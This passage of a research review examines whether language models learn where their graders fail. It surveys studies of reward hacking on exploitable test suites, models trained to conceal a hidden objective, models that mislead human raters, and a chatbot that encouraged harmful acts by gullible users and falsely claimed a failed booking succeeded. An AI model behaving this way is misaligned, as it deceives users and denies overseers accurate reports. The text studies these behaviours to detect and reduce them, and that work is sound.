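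The transfer depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the reserved flaws less than before. They suspect that their filter let through examples in which the model could have exploited a reserved flaw but didn't, and that the model learned to imitate those examples too.

One exchange shows that the model knew these were flaws. A user asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. The model replied that reward models favor this format and that such biases "do not reflect actual human preferences". It could therefore describe a blind spot, which is something the evaluator approves by mistake. After further training to conceal its objective, the model answered the same question by saying it found the format helpful.

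A separate test kept the preference fixed and varied who held it. The prompt included a news article that attributed a new preference, such as one for bullet points, either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model pursuing high scores should adopt the preference more readily when the article attributes it to reward models. For the Haiku model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training, so Haiku had learned to respond to reward models in particular. For Llama, the increase was small and could have been due to chance, so there is little evidence that it had learned this. The test also stated the preference in the prompt, and Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to distrust tests that do so.

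The experiments show that a model can represent an evaluator's blind spots and use that information where it has never been rewarded for doing so. Because the researchers wrote the list of flaws and then designed the rewards to match it, the results don't establish whether ordinary training produces such representations.

### What auditors recovered

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate their model without knowing its objective, and that three teams found it. Some methods elicited the model's knowledge by taking it out of its usual role. When investigators had it write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model flaws, compared with 11.4% when they had it complete a third-person passage about an assistant's strange behavior. Both methods almost always failed on the Llama version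 after its concealment training.

The trained model's activations were more revealing. A sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model contained a feature that became active when the trained model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. The feature was also active on the documents about reward-model flaws, which suggests the model had connected its separate habits to what it had read. In the ordinary model, however, the feature responds mostly to technical text such as chemistry, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might have ignored it. Nobody ran an auditing game on the Llama model to test this.

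*AuditBench* extends this work to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, including flattery and opposition to AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator different tools and measured how often one of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best text-based tools, and steering the target toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced good clues that the investigator misread or didn't use.

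Models that learned their behavior from documents were much easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. The best tool succeeded on more than 80% of attempts with the document-trained models, but its advantage on the conversation-trained models was modest and mostly disappeared after stronger concealment training. An instrument calibrated on models that learned a grader's flaws from documents could therefore pass that test and still miss the same knowledge in a model that acquired it through reward.

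### Changing what the grader can check

The contrastive experiments varied what the grader rewards but not what it can check. A large gap in behavior therefore shows that a model acts on the grader's preferences, but it doesn't show whether the model would act on the grader's inability to check something. The toy environment for o3 varied the stated chance of a check, but it stated that chance in the prompt, so the model could treat the figure as a bluff or part of a test.

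Researchers could adapt the contrastive method to vary what a model believes its grader can check. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. One copy of a model would read documents about a grader that runs all submitted code but can't look up references, and another copy would read about a grader that looks up every reference but can't run code. Both sets of documents would say that the grader, users and the developer all want working code and real references. Otherwise, a model might infer that nobody cares about whatever goes unchecked, the same problem that made a single belief insufficient.

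Each copy would then be asked to write a program and report its measured running time, with references for the method it used. It would have no way to run code or search for sources, so the honest response would be to admit that it couldn't measure the time or confirm the references.

| False content in the response | Copy 1: grader runs code only | Copy 2: grader looks up references only |
|---|---|---|
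| Invented running time | 10% | 26% |
| Invented reference | 30% | 12% |

A model that acts on the grader's reach should invent whatever that grader can't check. The measure would average the two differences:

reach gap = ½ × [(invented references in copy 1 − copy 2) + (invented running times in copy 2 − copy 1)]

In this example, the reach gap is ½ × [(30 − 12) + (26 − 10)] = 17 points. Now suppose that the first copy believes only that its grader is more lenient overall, and invents 26% of running times and 30% of references, while the second copy invents 10% and 12%. The reach gap is then ½ × [(30 − 12) + (10 − 26)] = 1 point. Averaging the two differences therefore removes most of the effect of general leniency, as long as leniency affects both kinds of invention about equally.

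The documents should describe only the grader's access to tools and never mention an invented reference that the grader missed. The model would then have to infer the blind spot, unlike the models that were given a list of flaws.

A grader that can't check a reference may reject it instead of accepting it. A second pair of copies could read about graders with the same limits that reject anything they can't confirm. These graders would have no blind spot for invented references or running times, so a model that tracks blind spots should stop inventing them, while one that just takes less care over unchecked work would continue. Researchers could first run the experiment on a model trained to exploit whatever weaknesses it reads about. They should find a large gap there, which would make a null result in other models easier to interpret.

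## Whether the estimate forecasts reward hacking

Planted beliefs about a grader can change what a model does, but developers would gain more from a measurement that warned them before a model began to hack its tests. Beigi and colleagues tried to build one. As coding models trained against an exploitable test suite, they repeatedly measured how well the models could describe the difference between passing the tests and doing the task. They call this ability Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME).

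### Three components and three measurements

PRIME combines judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests would accept it, and explaining how it could pass the tests while failing the task. The first two are close to the correctness and acceptance estimates, and the third comes closest to describing a blind spot.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model, and about 3,200 competition programming problems. The model saw the problem statements but never the tests, and its reward was the share of tests that its program passed. The test software had three known weaknesses that each let a program be marked as passing without solving the problem. A complete test suite measured the gold reward, which the model did not train on.

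Two AI judges rated the model's chain of thought from 0 to 5 for each component. The researchers also asked the model directly about each component, and the same judges rated its answers. The judges' ratings matched human annotators' ratings on 92% of the examples that people checked. Finally, the researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each question, just before it answered, and built linear probes from them.

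Their forecasts rely on the direct questions, asked about finished solutions that pass the exploitable tests but fail the complete ones:

PRIME score = share of these solutions for which all three answers rate 4 or 5

### Signs before the hacking starts

The three components appeared in order, all before hacking became frequent. The table gives the training step at which each passed the researchers' threshold.

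| Component | In the activations | In the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting acceptance | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the gap | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164, when hacks first made up at least a quarter of the model's solutions in two evaluations in a row. The hack rate eventually reached about 65%. The share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

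The gaps between these steps depend partly on the threshold. A rating of answers and a rate of hacking are different quantities, so one can cross 0.25 well before the other even if both start to rise together. The forecast is stronger evidence. For it, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, grouped them by PRIME score and current hack rate, and looked up the hack rate 20 steps later.

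| PRIME score | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now in between | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had high scores reached a 37% hack rate within 20 steps, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked often but had low scores. A developer who watched only the hack rate would have expected the opposite order.

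However, the comparison controls for the current hack rate but not for how long the model has trained. On average, the PRIME score passed 0.35 at step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. A checkpoint with a high score but little or no hacking is therefore likely to come from shortly before sustained hacking begins. The step number alone might predict hacking nearly as well.

Beigi and colleagues also gave each checkpoint a set of unrelated questions that reveal broader misalignment. The PRIME score accounted for 77% of the variation between checkpoints in misaligned answers, and it rose about 45 steps before they did. Both quantities grow during training, so this result has the same weakness.

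### A forecast without any estimate of the evaluator

A simpler method can forecast hacking from behavior alone. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, simulate a training run by keeping three probabilities for each programming problem: that the model's answer will be correct, a hack, or something else. At each simulated step, the program draws answers at random from these probabilities and then updates them, roughly by the rule

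new probabilities ∝ a × (old probabilities) + b

Here *a* strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and *b* adds new ones. Both depend on the answers just sampled, so a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. The program learns *a* and *b* from real training runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start hacking in at least half of its answers, under eight training set-ups not used in the fitting. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3% and had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real onsets. Estimates based on five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%.

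SimHack uses no information about what the model knows about its evaluator. Its success is consistent with the selection argument that reward can spread a hack the model has never understood, so an accurate forecast is weak evidence that the model has an internal estimate of its evaluator's knowledge. SimHack requires earlier runs in the same training environment, which a developer may not have. The initial hack rate alone predicted the time to reach the threshold poorly, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

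The 325 training runs that Deng and colleagues collected could provide a fairer test of PRIME. Repeated runs of the same set-up started hacking at different steps. Researchers could compare checkpoints from the same step of several such runs to see whether the runs with higher PRIME scores started hacking sooner. They could also test whether adding the score to SimHack reduces its errors.

### Exploit recognition missing from the chain of thought

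Beigi and colleagues directly asked the model to look for a way that the solution could pass despite failing the task. In about a third (32.7%) of the cases where the model recognized an exploit, its chain of thought had not mentioned it. The model may have used this knowledge without writing it down, but it may also have recognized the exploit only when asked.

The probes don't settle whether the estimate forecasts reward hacking. Their readings were high even on examples where a component appeared in the direct answer but not in the chain of thought. But the researchers recorded the activations after the question, so the readings can't show what the model represented while it was writing the program.

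Other studies report very different figures for how often models write about their hacks. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models against a test suite with similar weaknesses. The reasoning omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for the Llama and Gemma models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from leading developers and found an explicit rationale in the reasoning of 72% of hacking episodes. Many of these rationales treated the exploit as ordinary problem-solving, so even a model that writes about its shortcut may not mention what the evaluator would miss.

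### Switching the evaluator during training

At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40% and the PRIME score was 0.74, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward, without telling the model about the change.

In three of the copies, the researchers fixed two of the three weaknesses in the test software, and each copy turned to the remaining one. After 60 steps, that exploit accounted for 85–91% of all hacks in each copy, and its rate was 49–61%. The model's explanations of the exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before the model used it more often.

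Selection alone could explain why the model shifted to the remaining exploit, because only that exploit still earned reward. The improvement in its explanations is harder to attribute to habit alone. But the model got no description of the new tests, so it could learn about them only through its rewards, and a few rewarded hacks might improve its explanations before they visibly change its hack rate. Ruling this out would require describing the new tests to the model before it receives any reward.

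Another copy trained on the gold reward. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the exploitable tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

This is consistent with a model that stopped using an exploit it still understood, but part of the speed has a simpler cause. The model was still hacking 3% of the time when the exploitable tests returned. Suppose selection multiplies the odds of a hack by the same factor at every step. The number of steps needed is then proportional to the logarithm of the total increase in the odds:

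- from 3% to 25%, the odds grow about 11-fold, and ln 10.8 ≈ 2.4;
- from 0.01% to 25%, they grow about 3,300-fold, and ln 3,333 ≈ 8.1.

A model that began at a hypothetical 0.01% would take about 3.4 times as long as one that began at 3%, even if neither represented anything about its evaluator. The actual difference was a factor of 7.5, so the leftover hacks may explain much of it, but not all.

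With random rewards, the PRIME score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps, and the hack rate fell to between 4% and 7%. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the ability persists under any consistent reward and fades under an inconsistent one. Random rewards might also have made the model worse at assessing code or at writing clear answers, which would lower the score regardless of what the model knew about the tests.

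### What the activations add

Beigi and colleagues' probes predicted which answers the judges would rate highly, with AUROCs of 86 for judging correctness, 90 for predicting acceptance and 85 for explaining the gap. The figures were 82, 86 and 81 on types of exploit not used to build the probes, so the probes were not just recognizing the code of one exploit. They also worked on solutions that weren't hacks, and probes built from shuffled labels did little better than chance.

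To test whether the directions affect behavior, the researchers removed all three from the model's activations as it worked. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. Accuracy on ordinary coding questions with no evaluator barely changed, from 61% to 59%. When they instead removed a direction associated with coding success, accuracy fell to 44%.

The intervention also led the model to write fewer solutions that passed the exploitable tests while partly solving the task, and more that failed outright. Beigi and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions contribute to behavior aimed at the evaluator, and they warn against treating the intervention as a way to prevent hacking without side effects. The directions may encode a general tendency to write whatever the tests accept, honestly or not. Such a tendency would involve the evaluator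 but wouldn't require the model to represent where the evaluator errs.

### What the PRIME score measures

Judges give higher PRIME scores to more explicit answers, without checking whether those answers are right. They are told to give the top rating to a clear judgment of correctness with a specific reason, and not to consult any test results. The model's score for answers about correctness passed the threshold at step 27, but at step 40 its reasoning still presented 82% of the known hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, that share had fallen to 14%, and the model acknowledged that the output was wrong in 74% of cases. The early rise in the score therefore shows that the model had begun to give definite judgments, though most of its judgments about hacks were still wrong.

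The score also covers only known hacks, so a model could score well by learning to say that every solution is wrong but would pass weak tests, and to suggest some mechanism. Asking about honest solutions too, and counting how many the model wrongly calls hacks, would expose this. Brier scores against the tests' actual verdicts would expose it more precisely.

The questions also indicate that the evaluator has limits. Their wording was the same at every checkpoint, so it alone doesn't explain why the score rose. But training might have made the model better at answering such questions without making it think about tests more often while it works.

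The probes have the same problems because their labels come from the model's own answers. A probe that reads the activations just before an answer may be predicting what the model is about to write, and the judges' ratings depend on how explicit that answer is. The probe is not an independent check on whether the answer reflects knowledge of the tests.

Beigi and colleagues also built the directions at step 200 and applied them to all earlier checkpoints. A rising reading means the model's activations were becoming more like the late model's. Many things change during 200 steps of training, and some of these changes could lie along the same directions. Researchers could measure how much they contribute by building the directions separately at an early checkpoint, or by tracking some quality unrelated to tests in the same way.

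Finally, every reward in the study came from running code. Programming texts often discuss weaknesses in test software, and each weakness works the same way every time. A human rater's errors are less regular, so a model could get good at explaining flaws in test software and still be poor at predicting what a person would miss.

### Measuring ability and use separately

A low hack rate is weak evidence of what a model knows. A behavioral test would have rated the copy trained on the gold reward as almost clean, yet that copy could still explain the exploits as well as before. The PRIME score would have misled a developer in the opposite direction. During training on exploitable tests, sustained hacking began around 20 steps after the score reached about 0.55. The copy's score stayed above that level while it hacked less and less. The score therefore forecasts hacking only if the model continues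 to train against tests that reward hacking.

Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest PRIME score, 0.82, of the models compared for the effect of instruction tuning, but it hacked 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time, but a lack of ability could explain its low rate.

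Hu and colleagues gave other models ten passing programs from a trained Qwen agent as references for new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then hacked in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. This difference is hard to interpret because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a model with a low rate may not recognize the strategy, may be unable to carry it out, or may be unwilling to use it because of its training. GPT-5.5's other abilities make unwillingness the more likely explanation, but asking it to explain the programs would have tested more directly whether it recognized the strategy.

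A model can also describe a hack correctly in general but misdescribe its own use of it. Hu and colleagues questioned a Qwen model that had learned to hack its tests under a prompt that discouraged hacking. It still identified the techniques as reward hacks, but claimed it was using them to prevent reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues ask about "a submitted solution" without specifying who wrote it, so their questions would probably miss this rationalization. Asking about the same program twice, once as the model's own and once as someone else's, would reveal it.

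Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate what a model encodes from what it relies on. Their example is a résumé screener that can tell an applicant's gender but shouldn't base its decision on it. If v is the direction for gender, they replace the applicant's reading along v with another applicant's and measure

reliance = score after the replacement − original score

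Applying the same measure to evaluators would mean testing whether a model chooses a different solution when its activations represent another evaluator's blind spot. This would require a direction that represents the blind spot, and nobody has shown that the PRIME directions do.

### Directions that reduce reward hacking

Three papers from October and November 2026 use directions in a model's activations to reduce reward hacking. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) steer models while they work, and Fel and colleagues (2026) use a direction to change the reward during training. All three cut hacking sharply, but their directions describe the task or the model's own behavior rather than the evaluator's knowledge.

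| Study | What the direction separates | Hacking without it | Hacking with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues | Stories of tasks going badly or well | 97% | 39% |
| Meek and colleagues | Reasoning that moves toward a hack or declines one | 27% | 0–3% |
| Fel and colleagues | Forbidden and permitted actions, or dishonest and correct solutions | Nearly 100% | Almost none |

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had models write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or reviving a sourdough starter, with no mention of cheating. The direction derived from these stories also responded to failure in coding work. Its reading rose when the researchers told the model that its program had failed more times, but did not rise comparably when they reported a longer test run. On an impossible coding benchmark, the rise over the preceding turns separated Qwen3.6-27B's cheating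 runs from its honest ones with an AUROC of 77. No particular level predicted cheating, since 73% of the honest runs reached the level at which others cheated.

When the researchers subtracted a moderate amount of this direction, Qwen still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Its use of the exploit changed but its understanding of the tests apparently didn't, a separation the gold-reward copy also showed. Doubling the amount eliminated cheating, but for a bad reason, since in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

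The moderate dose was also about ten times the natural rise before a hack, so ordinary variation along the direction probably explains only part of the cheating. The pattern differed between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reading was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, although subtracting the direction still reduced hacking. In Gemma, steering had no effect on a business task whose instructions didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's file was allowed.

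Meek and colleagues derived their direction from Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on impossible coding tasks. When they translated it into words, they got "trick" and "disguised" at one end and words for "confirm" and "correct" at the other. These words describe a dishonest act and don't refer to what a particular grader can check.

Their most selective method intervenes only when the activation h goes too far in the hacking direction v. If τ is the highest reading they allow, the rule is

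new h = h − max(0, v·h − τ) × v

Below the limit, nothing changes. With suitable limits, hacking fell from 27% to 3% or less, and the model solved about as many ordinary problems as before. Instructing the model to follow a list of integrity principles reduced hacking to 2%, but adding a sentence that told it to disregard such rules undid most of the benefit. The test set contained only 30 tasks, each attempted twice, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

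The direction transferred partly to other subjects. On written tasks that invite reward hacking, steering with the same direction reduced hacking from 42% to 28%. When the researchers optimized the direction again with target sentences suited to these tasks, steering reduced hacking to 6%, but 11% of the answers were degenerate. They also steered the model while it wrote stories in which honesty would harm the main character's interests. The character lied in 33% of stories without steering, 56% with strong steering toward hacking and 27% with equally strong steering away from it. These stories had no grader to exploit, so the direction seems to partly represent dishonesty in general.

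In Fel and colleagues' experiment, a model had to find an arithmetic expression for a hidden target number without opening a file that contained the number. The reward counted only correct answers, so opening the file carried no penalty. Ordinary training raised the share of runs in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted from the reward a penalty for activations that resembled hacking. With this penalty, the model almost never opened the file and solved 96–98% of the problems honestly.

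The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, and the model opened a forbidden file in at most 0.4% of runs. But the chess task offered the same kind of shortcut, so this is transfer to a new subject more than to a new kind of exploit. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would prevent hacking during training, so each such penalty must be tested separately.

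These directions could reduce hacking whether or not the model has a detailed estimate of its evaluator's errors. A small change to Fel and colleagues' task would help test whether a direction represents what a reviewer can check. One version of the prompt would state that the reviewer sees which files the model opens, and the other would state that the reviewer sees only the final answer. Opening the file would be equally forbidden in both versions, so a direction for forbidden acts should give similar readings. A direction that represents what the reviewer can check should give different readings, and swapping its reading between the two versions should change how often the model opens the file.

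## Whether the estimate explains sycophancy and misleading answers

Human evaluators, unlike test suites, miss different things depending on what they know and how long they look. A model trained on human approval might learn what each person will miss, or it might just become more convincing to everyone. Most experiments with human evaluators have measured only whether models become more convincing.

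### Raters with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks for which they could calculate a gold reward. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for that answer. Several people with no time limit had already determined which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

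The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters, using cheaper proxies for human judgment as rewards. For reading, one reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, the researchers found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This proxy agreed with human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

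People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
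|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators had not become lazier.

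Wen and colleagues also found that the trained reading model invented relevant-sounding evidence, such as statistics, and picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments consistently supported one choice, while the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. It made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One wrong program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

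In Wen and colleagues' study, training rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, and the evaluators also wrote simple tests, so a program that worked only on simple inputs would pass both. Training could therefore produce such programs without the model estimating what a rater would accept. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write, but they didn't ask it what a rater would accept or vary what it knew about the rater.

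When they trained models on the gold reward instead, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false approvals rose much less than under the proxies. Because this reward counted only the chosen answer, the reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves as unsure. The imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to have made the wrong answers persuasive.

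### A probe for deliberate deception

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading outputs from the model's activations. They adapted a probe that Anthropic had used on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately train to write flawed code when a trigger appears. The original probe compares a model's activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it is a helpful AI, and it had detected the sleeper agent's flawed code with an AUROC of 99.3. On the model that had learned to mislead people without researchers intending it, even the best of many variants did little better than guessing.

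A sleeper agent has learned two behaviors, and its activations may differ sharply between them. A model that has only become more fluent at defending its answers may have no such difference to detect. But the probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacked a correctness estimate, because a question about being a helpful AI has little to do with whether a particular program works or whether a rater would notice that it doesn't. Mallen and colleagues' truth probes, which still worked when a model gave Bob's wrong answers, would have been a better starting point.

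### Missing information in the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's judgment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories. The trained model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't reliably favor right answers. The trained model's main remaining way to earn reward was therefore to sound plausible.

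When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the proxy reward rose with it. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its proxy reward rose. So the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

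Wen and colleagues said the limited information was part of the design, since real raters also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defense of the reward model but not of the shortened stories given to the trained model. Although a rater who can't consult the passage has a blind spot, a model that hasn't read the passage has no basis for estimating whether an answer is correct, so when it defends a wrong answer it is mostly guessing rather than knowingly misleading anyone.

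The critique undermines only part of the result. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they reran only one of the three training set-ups. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a much smaller loss. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have favored dense code whether or not dense code confused people. The experiment is still evidence that a flawed reward can make errors more convincing, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary training does this.

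### Users who can be exploited

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs or steal. Background text in the prompt gave the model information about who was judging it, implying that the user was either gullible and overdependent on the chatbot or independent. Exploitable users gave better ratings to answers that encouraged the harmful act, and the others did not.

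Even when only 2% of the users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. In one pair of nearly identical prompts, changing the user's character traits changed the answer. The result also held when the prompts didn't describe the exploitable users as gullible, so the model could rely on other cues.

This is better evidence that a model tracks an evaluator's weakness than a general rise in persuasiveness would be, because a model can become more persuasive to everyone without distinguishing between raters. Some hypothetical approval rates show why the model can't target 2% of users in the same way.

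| What the model does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only exploitable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A model that couldn't tell the users apart would do best by giving everyone sound advice. To gain the last 1.4 points, it needs information that distinguishes the exploitable users from the others and has to use it when answering, which is enough to count as an estimate of the evaluator.

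The estimate may be very limited, though. The model might have learned to encourage users with certain traits without representing that these users would approve of bad advice. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular cue triggers. Giving the model a description of a user with an unfamiliar weakness would help distinguish the two explanations. For example, a model that tracked weaknesses might give false calculations to a skeptical user who can't do arithmetic, while a model with a learned trigger would lack the cue to do so.

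The targeting was hard to detect by other means. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original. When a similar model reasoned before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It sometimes expressed willingness to manipulate users for their own benefit, but a monitor looking for a plan to win approval would have missed most of these cases.

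In another scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking software returned an error, but the user saw neither the attempt nor the error. Training on user ratings taught the model to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first learned instead to talk users out of booking. Every user had the same limited view, so these results can't show whether the model would have been honest with a user who could see the error.

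The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues argue only that some real users might give such feedback. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it. The model can therefore exploit only weaknesses that annotators tend to share, unless the annotator is also the person it is talking to.

### Why models agree with users

In cases of sycophancy, a model has more evidence about what its evaluator believes, because users often reveal their beliefs. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that people and reward models tended to rate answers higher when they agreed with the user. This suggests that models are sycophantic because their evaluators reward it.

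Newer work finds a weaker and less uniform preference for agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) calculated how often the preferred answer in three collections of human preferences was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's voters but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Whether raters have a blind spot for flattery therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they are judging.

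Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message. This raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, as we would expect if models adapt their answers to what they know about a user. But earlier conversation from a different user also raised it, while long analytical text slightly lowered it, so part of the effect seems to come from personal conversation in general.

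Some experiments have tested the effects of the user's opinion and the user's expertise separately. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed this rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

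Wang and colleagues found that activations for the three levels of user expertise largely overlapped, and concluded that the models don't encode expertise. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because they compared activations in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where the model is about to produce a single letter, and earlier layers could still contain information about the user. The small effect on behavior could also result from two tendencies that offset each other. A model might agree more with experts because it treats their opinions as better evidence, and more with beginners because they are less likely to notice a mistake.

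The user's stated answer affects the model's internal computation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) ran three small models on the same questions with and without a wrong opinion, then copied activations from one run into the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to affect the final position in the prompt around layer 12, and the model began retrieving an answer only at layer 17. Removing a few attention heads that carried the opinion eliminated most of the sycophancy and hardly changed accuracy on questions without an opinion.

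Mostly the same heads were important when the user phrased the opinion differently or the question had no listed choices. Different heads were responsible when the user only asked "Are you sure?", which doesn't name an answer. Chen and colleagues therefore found a representation of which answer the user prefers. It doesn't include what the user knows or could check, and the model doesn't need that information to agree.

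### Agreement when the user isn't watching

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that models agree with false claims because they give the claims too much weight as evidence. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions the models could answer correctly, and added a statement endorsing a wrong answer. The models followed the statement much more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed an outside source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. These models evidently respond to reliability, although this part of the experiment varied the source's stated accuracy and not the user's.

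The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both. To check that the models understood the difference, they added a separate choice in which the better option depended on whether the user would receive the response.

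Agreement didn't fall when the user could no longer see the answer, which is evidence against the idea that models agree because they expect this user to approve. However, neither condition rewarded the model for the user's approval, so the experiment can't show what happens when approval is rewarded. Earlier training on approval could also have left models with a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user can't see the answer.

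If a user's false claim changes the model's correctness estimate, the model is mistaken when it agrees but isn't knowingly misleading the user. Some sycophancy doesn't fit this account. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models are less likely to challenge a false statement when a user asks for information than when the user asks them to verify it. The models could recognize the false statements but didn't always mention them.

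Shapira and colleagues also found that sycophancy shares a mechanism with useful behavior. When they set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two small models, sycophancy fell, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise or validation of a user's moral views. A model might still depend on an acceptance estimate for such flattery, where there is often no fact to weigh.

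### Users who know more or less

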